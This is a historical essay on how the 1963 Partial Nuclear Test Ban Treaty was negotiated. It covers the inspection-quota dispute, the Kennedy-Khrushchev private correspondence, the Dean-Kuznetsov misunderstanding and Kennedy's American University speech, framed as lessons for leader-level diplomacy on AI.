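# The Harriman mission to Moscow in 1963 and leader-level diplomacy on AI

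## The test ban dispute and the people who settled it

In the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and later most other countries, promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Small American and British teams settled the text with the Soviet government in Moscow between 15 and 25 July 1963. Before that, the three governments had negotiated almost continuously in Geneva for more than three years, holding 353 meetings by TIME's count, without agreeing on a treaty. The difference in speed still interests people who want the American and Chinese governments to agree on limits to AI, because AI systems change a good deal in the time an arms control conference usually takes. The heads of government prepared for the Moscow talks themselves, through private letters and public speeches, and sent negotiators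 who could speak for them. It is harder to say how much of the speed this explains, since the Moscow teams also inherited years of other people's work.

### The leaders and their negotiators

John F. Kennedy had been president of the United States since January 1961. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the test ban throughout, told ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, that Kennedy took office with no real interest in arms control but admired Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and tended to listen to him. Goodby considered Macmillan the "unsung hero" of the treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier since 1958, personally announced most of the many Soviet shifts on testing.

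Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, the American under secretary of state for political affairs, to Moscow as his special envoy. A special envoy negotiates on a single task, with the leader's authority and direct access to the leader. Lord Hailsham, Britain's minister of science, led the British team but had little freedom to negotiate. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, he acknowledged to the Americans on 12 July that his orders were to accept whatever limited ban Washington and Moscow agreed. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) records that Khrushchev presided on the first day and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, took over from 16 July until the end.

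### Why governments wanted a ban

Public pressure for a test ban came mostly from concern about fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion spreads over a wide area. In March 1954 American scientists exploded a device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that yielded about fifteen megatons, the force of fifteen million tons of TNT, instead of the eight they expected. Debris fell on the inhabitants of an atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, giving both groups radiation sickness. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a 2001 American government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

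Governments also had reason to want a ban because it would slow the arms race, since weapon designers learn from tests. American officials disagreed about which side that would favour. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, thought in 1962 that a ban on all tests would probably help the United States, which was already ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued in April 1963 that American superiority depended on testing in every environment.

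The other reason was the spread of nuclear weapons. Only four countries had tested one by 1961, but in March 1963 Kennedy said there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. American officials worried most about China, and Soviet officials about West Germany. Burr and Montford report that analysts at the American arms control agency doubted a test ban would hold back new nuclear powers by itself, but expected it to improve the chances of other measures that might.

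A comprehensive ban, including underground tests, would have served all of these aims to some degree. A three-environment ban (atmosphere, outer space, under water) would deal with fallout but let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, objected that the public would believe the competition was ending while designers used data from underground blasts to improve warheads. He would accept the narrower treaty only if everyone also paused underground tests while negotiations on them continued, and he suggested a term of five years. Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, refused. He could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the underground talks failed, and he thought an end to fallout was worth having on its own. Khrushchev's prediction was sound, as underground testing became routine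 after 1963.

### Earthquakes, black boxes and spies

A country can detect most above-ground tests from outside the tester's borders by sampling the air for debris or picking up sound and radio waves. But according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the first sign of an underground explosion can only be a seismic wave, and earthquakes make seismic waves too. The West therefore demanded on-site inspection. Alexander Akalovsky, an American negotiator and interpreter, described this to ADST as the right to send a team to see what had happened if a wiggle on the seismograph looked suspicious.

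Scientists from both blocs met at a Conference of Experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to try to define the problem. They proposed a network of about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships, and concluded that it would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They agreed that inspectors would still need to visit the sites of some tremors, but did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a visit was necessary.

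American confidence in that network did not last the year. Air force analysts studied the seismic records of a new series of underground tests and concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that the United States would have to inspect every Soviet tremor equal to half a kiloton or more, about 1,715 a year, to have a real chance of catching small tests. A country might also muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavity, a method called "decoupling". In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton test look like a half-kiloton one. But even a ten-kiloton bomb would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and several of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone could dig one.

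The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists had been right to object, but secrecy around the work delayed the correction for several years. As American seismology improved, the number of inspections that Washington called essential fell. This is awkward for the official Western position that science alone should fix the number.

"Black boxes" were meant to reduce the need for visits by inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists described them in March 1963 as unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment, placed in areas of seismic activity. Good records from nearby would let seismologists identify more tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to check. In September 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three such stations on Soviet soil, "mechanical control without men". Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev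 on Nuclear Testing*, objected that the three sites then on offer all lay outside the most active zones. He said stations there would help detect tremors but do little to identify what caused them, and he wanted several around Kamchatka and Tashkent instead. The two sides moved closer on this issue in January 1963, when Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

The two sides disagreed about inspectors. Khrushchev regarded them as spies, and he had some reason to. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country, and American officials had said publicly that it would bring intelligence benefits. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that he also opposed inspections because inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was.

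### Geneva and the end of the moratorium

The three powers opened their Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon Tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958. It was the regular forum for the dispute, with professional delegations in standing session. The first great obstacle was the Soviet demand for a veto over any inspection. The Americans wanted inspection to follow almost automatically from a suspicious signal. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested fixing a yearly quota of inspections in advance, so that nobody would need to vote on each one. This removed the quarrel over the veto, but the parties now had to agree on the size of the quota.

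The delegations came fairly close to agreement in the spring of 1960. They had accepted the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and temporarily halt those. The heads of government were to settle the two remaining points, the number of inspections and the length of the halt, at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed over the incident, ending this attempt at leader-level diplomacy three years before the Harriman mission.

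The talks then deteriorated. In March 1961 the Soviet side demanded that three administrators, one Western, one Communist and one neutral, run the control system by unanimous consent. When he met Kennedy in Vienna that June, Khrushchev tied the test ban to general and complete disarmament, which made a ban unattainable.

Meanwhile all three powers had stopped testing. The moratorium rested on separate public statements, each with its own conditions, rather than a signed agreement. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it did not resume testing. Khrushchev said the same week that the Soviet Union would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test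 again, and did so two days later. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring.

Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking a truce. Khrushchev replied, correctly as a matter of law, that there had never been an agreement to break. But neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing, and France had not tested since April, as the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* points out. The Soviet decision to test again is therefore hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's own pledge. In Washington, the episode became a strong argument against any further testing halt without controls.

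The Geneva conference adjourned for good on 29 January 1962. In March the talks moved to a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, also in Geneva, where France never took its seat and the three nuclear powers kept a smaller group of their own for the test ban. The committee made no more progress than the conference had. Robert Martin, who served on the American delegation, recalled to ADST that even with every technical provision in order, a deal required Washington and Moscow to each make a political decision at the same time.

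### Seven inspections or three

By then the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In 1960 the West had asked for about 20 on Soviet territory, one for every five unidentified tremors above a set strength, and the Soviet Union had offered three. In May 1961 the West lowered its figure to a possible 12. That November the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that each country's own instruments were enough. Late in 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three.

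Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister that autumn, and the Soviet side came away thinking Washington would settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it. Kennedy corrected the figure in his letter of 28 December, but Soviet negotiators went on citing the lower one. To Khrushchev, it must have looked as though the Americans had raised their demand after he met it.

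Early in 1963 the West reduced its demand to seven inspections, and Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to accept five. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he would not add a single one. Goodby recalled that the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty with only three inspections, at least unless the Soviet Union first explained what inspectors would be free to do. Soviet negotiators would not discuss that until the West accepted their number. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan wrote that the real impasse was that he wanted to settle the quota before the procedures, while they needed most of the procedures before they could fix a quota.

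Burr and Montford doubt that splitting the difference at five would have worked, because the sides had also not agreed how large an area a team could search, who could serve on it, or what kind of tremor would justify a visit. A three-environment ban required no agreement on these points, since each side already trusted its own instruments above ground. Britain and the United States had offered a draft of such a ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union had turned it down.

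### From instructions to ratification

A negotiator's written instructions set out what he may offer, what he must obtain and what he must refer home. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that in Harriman's instructions, dated 10 July, Kennedy asked him to seek the widest ban he could get and, if a comprehensive ban proved impossible, to settle for one covering three environments.

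Once negotiators agree on a text, they initial it, which fixes the wording but commits no government. Harriman and Hailsham carried the initialled pages home to report. More senior officials usually sign the treaty next. The foreign ministers Gromyko and Lord Home signed for the Soviet Union and Britain, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk signed for the United States. Each state then formally binds itself by ratifying the treaty. An American president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators voting have consented, so Kennedy's negotiators had the Senate in mind at every step. The test ban treaty took effect when all three governments had ratified it and deposited the documents with one another, four months to the day after the speech in which Kennedy announced the Moscow talks.

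| Date (1963) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy announces the Moscow talks in a speech at American University in Washington |
| 2 July | Khrushchev, speaking in East Berlin, offers a three-environment ban |
| 15 July | Talks open in Moscow |
| 25 July | Gromyko, Harriman and Hailsham initial the text |
| 5 August | Rusk, Gromyko and Home sign the treaty in Moscow |
| 24 September | The Senate consents to ratification, 80 votes to 19 |
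| 10 October | The treaty enters into force |

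## Private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev

Only Kennedy and Khrushchev could make the political decision that Robert Martin thought a test ban needed. They had been writing to each other privately since the autumn of 1961. Their letters were a leader channel, meaning direct communication between heads of government outside the regular forum. The channel helped end the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Less than two months later, Khrushchev used it to accept an offer that the Americans denied making, and the talks did not recover until the following June.

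### Opening the channel

Khrushchev wrote his first private letter to Kennedy on 29 September 1961, according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of the published correspondence. The two had met in Vienna that June, and the crisis over Berlin had grown worse since. Khrushchev told Kennedy that if he disagreed with the letter, he could consider that it "did not exist", and promised not to use the correspondence in public statements. *How Kennedy & Khrushchev's secret correspondence saved the world*, on the history website Gateway to Russia, quotes his explanation that only in confidential letters can people say what they think without worrying about the press. The arrangement let Khrushchev try out proposals that he would not have to defend in a speech and that Kennedy could ignore without giving offence.

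Georgi Bolshakov carried the letter. The State Department's *Kennedy-Khrushchev Exchanges*, the official edition of the correspondence, lists him as editor of *USSR* magazine and a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington. He gave the letter to Pierre Salinger, Kennedy's press secretary, who got it to the president in Newport, Rhode Island. On the Soviet side, apparently, only Bolshakov and Gromyko knew of the arrangement, and Khrushchev did not tell his own ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov. This comes second-hand, from Last Minute Lecture's *"Dear Mr. President" and "Dear Mr. Chairman"*, a study guide to a book by the historian Michael Beschloss. The carriers' roles are better supported. The index to the State Department edition lists Bolshakov and Salinger in one footnote on the "Pen Pal" letters, and the department's documents on the Berlin negotiations of November 1961 include a source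 note naming Salinger as the recipient of another Khrushchev letter.

More people saw the letters in Washington. The State Department's *List of Sources* mentions a separate file for the "so-called Pen Pal correspondence". Kennedy relied on two specialists to interpret Khrushchev's letters, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, who had both been ambassador in Moscow. Thompson believed in personal contact between leaders. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, reports that he encouraged Kennedy to go to Vienna because he had watched Eisenhower and Khrushchev meet in 1959 and thought the meeting had done some good.

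*Meeting on the Soviet Union*, the University of Virginia Press' online annotated transcript of Kennedy's secret tape, records that he spent nearly an hour and a half with the two men on 29 September 1962. They had a letter from Khrushchev dated the day before. In the transcript, Kennedy reads out a passage in which Khrushchev notes "with satisfaction" that Kennedy seems to agree in principle to a moratorium on underground tests alongside a three-environment ban. Kennedy had not agreed to a moratorium on Khrushchev's terms, and told him so in October. In the same reply, Kennedy welcomed "this channel" for private, frank communication and wrote that he thought the two governments were nearer to agreement on testing than on other issues. Khrushchev had a tendency to write down as settled what the other side had only discussed. It did no harm on this occasion because he was writing to Kennedy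 about Kennedy's own position, and Kennedy could correct him at once.

### The letters at the end of the Cuban crisis

Later that October Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Soviet officials had assured his government that they were sending no offensive weapons there. In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, Kennedy (1962) reminded Khrushchev that these assurances had come "both publicly and privately". Officials in Washington now had good reason to doubt that private Soviet messages were more reliable than public ones.

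The two leaders settled the Cuban missile crisis largely by letter, and in the rush they gave up much of the secrecy. Khrushchev had his message of 28 October, agreeing to remove the missiles, broadcast by radio. Kennedy answered without waiting for the official text, and the White House released his reply to the press at 4:35 that afternoon, according to the heading of *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962). Khrushchev also wrote a confidential letter that day, which Anatoly Dobrynin, Menshikov's successor as ambassador, passed to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, on the 29th. The channel now included the Soviet embassy, which Khrushchev had apparently bypassed in 1961.

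Both public letters ended by discussing disarmament, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange reprints those passages. Khrushchev wanted to continue exchanging views on prohibiting nuclear weapons, on general disarmament and on other ways of relaxing tension. Kennedy more specifically proposed giving priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban", and said his government would discuss them "at Geneva or elsewhere". In his confidential letter, Khrushchev warned that the crisis might repeat itself and that the two of them could not put off the issues containing "too much explosive material", though he allowed some time for passions to cool. Neither man had mentioned inspections, which their subordinates began discussing two days later.

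### What Dean told Kuznetsov

Dean and Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, discussed a test ban on 30 October and 7 November, while both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Dean gave his version the following February in a letter to William Foster, director of the American arms control agency, after hearing that Kuznetsov had described the talks quite differently in Geneva.

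By Dean's account, Kuznetsov asked in late October whether Washington could accept two or three detection stations on Soviet soil and two or three "invitational" inspections a year. Under an invitational system, the Soviet government would presumably decide whether to let each team in. Dean (1963) wrote in *Telegram 3127 from New York* that he answered "emphatically no" but added that Moscow would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted properly supervised stations and obligatory inspection.

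Kuznetsov asked for the second meeting, which was held at the Soviet mission. Dean brought an aide, Alexander Akalovsky, and Kuznetsov brought Timerbaev, a member of the mission. Kuznetsov read aloud, in English, a memorandum from Khrushchev that again specified two or three stations and two or three inspections. Dean found the wording so hedged that he could not tell whether inspectors would have an unquestioned right to visit. Kuznetsov then reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections. Dean wrote that he decided at this point to specify what "small" meant.

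Dean started from the formula behind the earlier American demands, which was one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. That meant 12 inspections if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such tremors a year, and up to 20 if there were as many as 100. Progress in Vela, the American research programme on detecting tests, would let Washington come down from 12, but to about eight or ten rather than two or three. Dean also wanted close to ten detection stations. Kuznetsov replied that his government would never agree to such figures and that "then there can be no agreement."

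Foster gave the official American version at the Geneva disarmament committee on 1 March 1963, and the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva* reproduces his statement. His version has the same number as Dean's, eight to ten, but differs on what Kuznetsov had said.

| Version | 30 October 1962 | 7 November 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, letter of 23 February 1963 | Kuznetsov asked about two or three invitational inspections; Dean refused | Kuznetsov again asked for two or three; Dean said around eight to ten |
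| Foster, statement of 1 March 1963 | Kuznetsov rejected all inspection; Dean spoke of "a small number" without a figure | Kuznetsov still rejected all inspection; Dean said something like eight to ten |
| Soviet delegation, as Foster reported it | Dean suggested two to four inspections | No separate claim about this meeting |

The two American versions may be compatible, since Washington did not count a visit that the host could refuse as an inspection. Which is closer to the truth still matters, because if Kuznetsov had already mentioned two or three, and Dean replied that he had a small number in mind and would be reasonable, Kuznetsov could honestly have reported to Moscow that Dean was willing to settle in that range. Other small numbers also came up. According to the U.S. Department of State, Dean maintained that only two of his eight to ten inspections had to be in areas without earthquakes,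 and in Foster's version, he placed two of the ten control posts in the quiet interior of the country. Dean later pointed out that the talks were meant to be informal and that there had been no interpreter, since Akalovsky, an interpreter by profession, had come as his aide.

There is also evidence against the Soviet version. After the November meeting Timerbaev checked the figures with Akalovsky, repeating "eight to ten" on-site inspections, and Akalovsky confirmed them. Kuznetsov's parting remark makes little sense if he thought Dean had offered what Moscow wanted. The Soviet figure also varied. Khrushchev understood Dean to have offered two to four inspections, while Foster told Dean in February that Kuznetsov was now claiming three. All of this comes from American officials, though, and Dean was defending his own conduct more than three months after the event. It seems fairly safe to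 conclude that Dean said eight to ten on 7 November. It is much less certain what he conveyed on 30 October, when he used the word "small" and gave no number.

According to Dean's letter, Kuznetsov had also asked for an earthquake map of the Soviet Union, and Dean sent him one on the State Department's instructions. That was an obvious occasion to put the inspection figure on paper too, but Dean does not mention doing so.

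### Khrushchev accepts and Kennedy corrects him

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He renewed the offer of two or three inspections, believing that this met Dean's terms.

Officials in Geneva had little chance of catching the mistake. On 3 December the Soviet delegate there, Semyon Tsarapkin, was still telling the conference that calling for inspection was "a tried and tested means of preventing agreement", as NZPA-Reuter reported in *Soviet Bars Inspection*. Sixteen days later Khrushchev dropped that position in a letter. A leader can move much faster than his delegation, but in this case it meant that no Soviet and American officials had gone over the terms together before he committed himself.

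In the same letter, Khrushchev mistook a second informal statement by Americans for their government's position. In September, scientists at the Pugwash conference in London, one of a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from both blocs, had endorsed the idea of "black box" stations. Khrushchev described this as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy replied on 28 December that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, and that the Americans who signed were private individuals, none of them a seismologist.

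Kennedy wrote that "there appears to have been some misunderstanding" about the number of inspections. He gave Dean's figure and added that he had hoped Khrushchev would match the American reduction by raising his own offer. He was willing to accept any reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, but he would not agree to confine inspections to earthquake zones, because tremors are most suspicious where earthquakes are rare. He proposed that a Soviet representative meet Foster.

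Each leader now believed that he had made the last concession. Khrushchev replied on 7 January 1963 that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three visits only to remove the remaining differences, which he called "a serious step in your direction." Kennedy's letter became public on 20 January, and the State Department printed Khrushchev's letters in its *Bulletin*, so neither man could any longer discreetly change the number of inspections he would accept.

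Foster's talks with Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, had begun on 14 January. They held ten meetings in New York and Washington, and British diplomats joined after the fourth. The two sides exchanged much technical material, including a list of 73 permanent Soviet seismic stations and measurements of background noise at proposed sites. But by the 18th Gromyko was telling the American ambassador that he was disappointed with Washington's approach, and on the 31st Fedorenko announced that the Soviet government was ending the talks and would continue in Geneva. In a briefing note quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings, American officials guessed that Moscow still wanted a treaty and hoped other countries in Geneva would press Washington to lower its demands.

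The quarrel became public in Geneva. Soviet delegates accused the United States of blocking an agreement after receiving major concessions. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the immediate result of the negotiations was an intense debate in Congress, including over whether any test ban was desirable. Foster came close to apologizing in his statement of 1 March, saying that if there had been a misunderstanding, "we deeply regret it", but he added that there could not have been one after Kennedy's letter of 28 December.

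### The offer to send envoys

On 16 March Macmillan tried to restart the talks by sending Kennedy a 13-page letter, ten pages of which reviewed the test ban negotiations. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter, he saw "considerable progress" in the public Soviet acceptance of inspection and in the narrowing of the gap to three visits against seven, but acknowledged that the talks were deadlocked. Over the next month he and Kennedy drafted a joint letter to Khrushchev, taking particular care with the paragraph on what to do next. On 13 April Macmillan accepted the substance of Kennedy's draft of that paragraph and suggested further changes, according to the notes to *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* (Kennedy, 1963). Macmillan had pressed for a new approach, but both men shaped the offer of envoys that Khrushchev received.

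Meanwhile Kennedy was preparing an offer of his own. Thompson, now back in Washington, sounded out Dobrynin informally about sending a personal representative to Moscow, and Dobrynin replied "without hesitation" that it was a very good idea. When Dobrynin pressed him for names, Thompson mentioned Secretary of State Rusk, Robert Kennedy and Harriman. He said he "understood" that the president would write the following week. Kennedy made the offer in a private message of 11 April, and the notes to that message record the exchange between Thompson and Dobrynin.

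Norman Cousins, a private citizen who edited the American magazine *Saturday Review*, also took part. He visited Khrushchev at his Black Sea retreat on 12 April, and Kennedy had asked him to explain that the dispute over the number of inspections was an honest misunderstanding. According to Cousins's book *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections by assuring them that this would secure a treaty. The Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for eight, he said, and he was not willing to go back to his colleagues for more. Historians rely mainly on Cousins for this account, but it fits Khrushchev's refusal in March to add even one inspection. It would also explain why a correction that seemed minor in Washington caused such resentment in Moscow.

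Kennedy and Macmillan sent their joint letter on 15 April. In the text telegraphed to Moscow by the U.S. Department of State, they argued for changing the method because, if the delegations carried on as before, each side might feel unable to move, since it would seem to be surrendering a point of substance without getting a definite treaty in exchange. They suggested agreeing on a quota of inspections covering several years, which would allow more flexibility than a yearly one. They also offered private three-way talks, either between the chief delegates in Geneva or, then or later, through "very senior representatives who would be empowered to speak for us" and would talk directly with Khrushchev in Moscow. If these talks brought the sides close enough to agreement, the three leaders could meet to complete it.

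The American and British ambassadors had instructions to hand the letter to Khrushchev personally within three days. Gromyko would not tell them where Khrushchev was going to be, and they did not deliver it until 24 April. A foreign ministry could delay even a letter between leaders, because the ambassadors needed it to arrange the appointment. If anyone raised Dean's conversations, the ambassadors were ready to reply that the United States had never intended to give the impression that it would accept only two to four inspections.

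Khrushchev answered Kennedy's private message before the joint letter. Dobrynin handed the reply to Thompson on 29 April, although another volume of the official documents dates it the 30th. Most of the reply, *Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, concerns other disputes, especially Cuba, Laos and the prospect of West Germany gaining some control over NATO's nuclear weapons. On testing, Khrushchev conceded nothing about inspections, complained that the Western governments had not moved their share of the way towards agreement, and put off a full answer until he replied to the joint letter. But he wrote that he liked the idea of a "duly authorized personal representative" with whom he could talk "unofficially and frankly", and suggested 10 to 12 June for the visit.

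Kennedy was not hopeful that spring. In May he said publicly that if agreement proved impossible, the genie might be out of the bottle for good, according to *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He and Macmillan made another joint proposal around the end of the month, and in early June Khrushchev agreed to receive their representatives, which the newspaper called a "surprising endorsement". Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June. *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963), also in The Press, quotes the objection of Craig Hosmer, a Republican spokesman on test ban policy, that "going hat in hand to Moscow" would achieve nothing. On 18 June Macmillan told the House of Commons that the correspondence had produced an agreement to send special representatives in mid-July, according to Hansard (1963), the record of British parliamentary debates.

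The arrangement was still fragile. On 21 June Kennedy reported a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and wrote that Khrushchev had probably ordered small atmospheric tests (*Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan*). He wondered whether to say something to the Russians. Macmillan replied the next day that he doubted a special private message was wise just before the talks, since he sensed that Khrushchev was wavering (*Message from Macmillan to President Kennedy*). If a leak forced them to comment, he wanted a mild statement that such signals only made a test ban more important. Kennedy's next private message directly about the talks may have been the one Harriman handed over on 15 July. Khrushchev later thanked Kennedy for it (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963).

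### Precautions against another wrong number

The simplest precaution would have been for Dean to give Kuznetsov a single sheet stating how many inspections Washington wanted, whether they were obligatory and how many stations would accompany them. Until then he had followed instructions to avoid figures, so as to get Moscow to accept the principle first. A written figure would also have made it harder to bargain later, but he gave up that advantage as soon as he said eight to ten aloud. A word like "small" is a poor substitute for a number because each side can report it home as whatever number it prefers.

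An interpreter and a note-taker would have helped with the October conversation, if the two sides had also compared notes, but would have helped less with the November one. Timerbaev and Akalovsky checked the November figure within minutes and agreed on it, yet Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy six weeks later as though the check had never happened. Perhaps Timerbaev's note did not reach the people who drafted the letter, or they preferred Kuznetsov's impression of the earlier meeting. The agreed record has to reach the leader's own staff, and in a channel this private it is easy to leave out the officials who would recognise a mistake.

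For that reason a second channel is probably worth more than a better record of the first. By December 1962 Khrushchev's ambassador in Washington, Dobrynin, could reach the president's brother. Khrushchev could have had him ask whether Dean's figure was the president's before telling his colleagues that three inspections would bring a treaty. Kennedy's answer would have disappointed him, but he would have received it before risking his standing on the number.

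## The American University speech as a public signal

By early June 1963 the leaders had agreed by letter to talk, but only the recipient of a private letter can hold its writer to it. Khrushchev had even told Kennedy that he could treat the first letter as though it had never existed. On 10 June Kennedy spoke publicly at American University's graduation ceremony in Washington. Senators, voters, allied governments and Soviet officials who had never seen the letters could now hold him to what he said.

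### Two announcements and a change of tone

Towards the end of the speech (*American University Commencement*, 1963), Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed that high-level discussions would soon begin in Moscow, "looking toward early agreement on a comprehensive test ban treaty". He also declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume.

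The halt had no end date and covered only the atmosphere. Its condition applied to "other states", which included France as well as the Soviet Union. Like the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, it was a public statement rather than a signed agreement. Kennedy acknowledged that the declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty. He wanted a comprehensive treaty, although the two sides had still not agreed on inspections. He did not mention the three-environment ban that Britain and the United States had offered the previous August.

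Most of the speech was about how Americans should think about the Soviet Union. Kennedy praised Soviet achievements in science, space and industry. He recalled that at least 20 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War, and compared the destruction to the devastation of the United States east of Chicago. He quoted claims from a Soviet text on military strategy, including that American "imperialists" were preparing for war, then warned his audience against forming an equally distorted picture of the other side.

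Kennedy repeated the usual accusations in the speech. He called communism "profoundly repugnant" and said the Communist drive to impose a system on other countries was the main cause of world tension. He also promised to make no deal with Moscow at the expense of other nations. These passages gave him some protection at home, and Khrushchev would have to put up with them if he wanted Soviet citizens to read the rest.

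### A draft that few officials saw

Kennedy decided to give the speech in late May, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*. Norman Cousins, the editor who had visited Khrushchev in April, helped persuade him with a letter urging a speech that would "create a whole new context for the pursuit of peace." JFK Facts' *On This Day* recounts that Cousins submitted a 16-page draft on 1 June and that the final version used some of its language. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, wrote the speech, and the two men revised it on the flight back from a mayors' conference in Honolulu. White House staff had meanwhile found a venue at American University, where the journalist Pauline Frederick gave up her place as speaker.

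Kennedy and Sorensen hid the speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case officials there tried to stop it. Secretary of State Rusk had the text by 9 June, when he discussed it by telephone with Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser. The Office of the Historian's *Notes on Telephone Conversation between Rusk and Kaysen, June 9* show that they were still checking the wording that day. Rusk pointed out that page 10 did not match a telegram, and that the language sent to Moscow left it "wide open" whether the three leaders might negotiate in person. Kaysen had also noticed the mismatch and offered to make the texts conform exactly. Careless wording about inspections had already delayed the two governments by half a year, so a final check by someone who knew the correspondence was worthwhile.

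Neither of the decisions Kennedy announced in the speech had been "widely known around the government" beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account from the papers of General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The secrecy protected the tone of the speech and probably the halt as well. Normal consultation would have given the Joint Chiefs a chance to repeat their objections to a ban before Kennedy committed himself. Arthur Schlesinger, another aide, thought secrecy was a bad way to prepare a major statement on foreign policy, but wrote in his diary that the State Department could never have produced such a speech.

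It also meant that the people who had to carry out the decisions started late. On 13 June senior officials were still discussing whether to focus the Moscow talks on a test ban or on an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. Officials responsible for testing met on 18 June to identify which of their activities might embarrass the president. Kennedy had also had little chance to prepare the senators whose votes he would need for a treaty. Senator Barry Goldwater called the speech a "dreadful mistake", and the Republican leaders in Congress, Everett Dirksen and Charles Halleck, warned that the new talks might end in "virtual surrender". The Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, called the speech an "appeasement cue".

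On balance, Kennedy seems to have been right to involve only a few people, mainly because the halt required no agency to change its plans that summer. If he had cancelled a test series about to begin, the same secrecy would have caused far more trouble.

The general public took little notice of the speech. The White House received 896 letters about it in the first week, compared with more than 28,000 about a bill on freight prices. The foreign press was more interested. In *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963), Murrow told Kennedy that Brazilian newspapers had given the speech major attention, but that the only two editorials he had from there were equivocal.

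### What the testing halt cost

Kennedy offered the halt in atmospheric testing as proof of American good faith, but it did very little to slow the weapons programme. According to the August memorandum in the Office of the Historian's collection, the United States would not have been ready for atmospheric tests until the summer of 1964, while officials expected a new Soviet series in the near future. This was part of the reason for making the announcement. If the Soviet Union tested, it would take the blame and Kennedy would no longer be bound by his promise. Until then, the United States could prepare its own tests without giving anything up.

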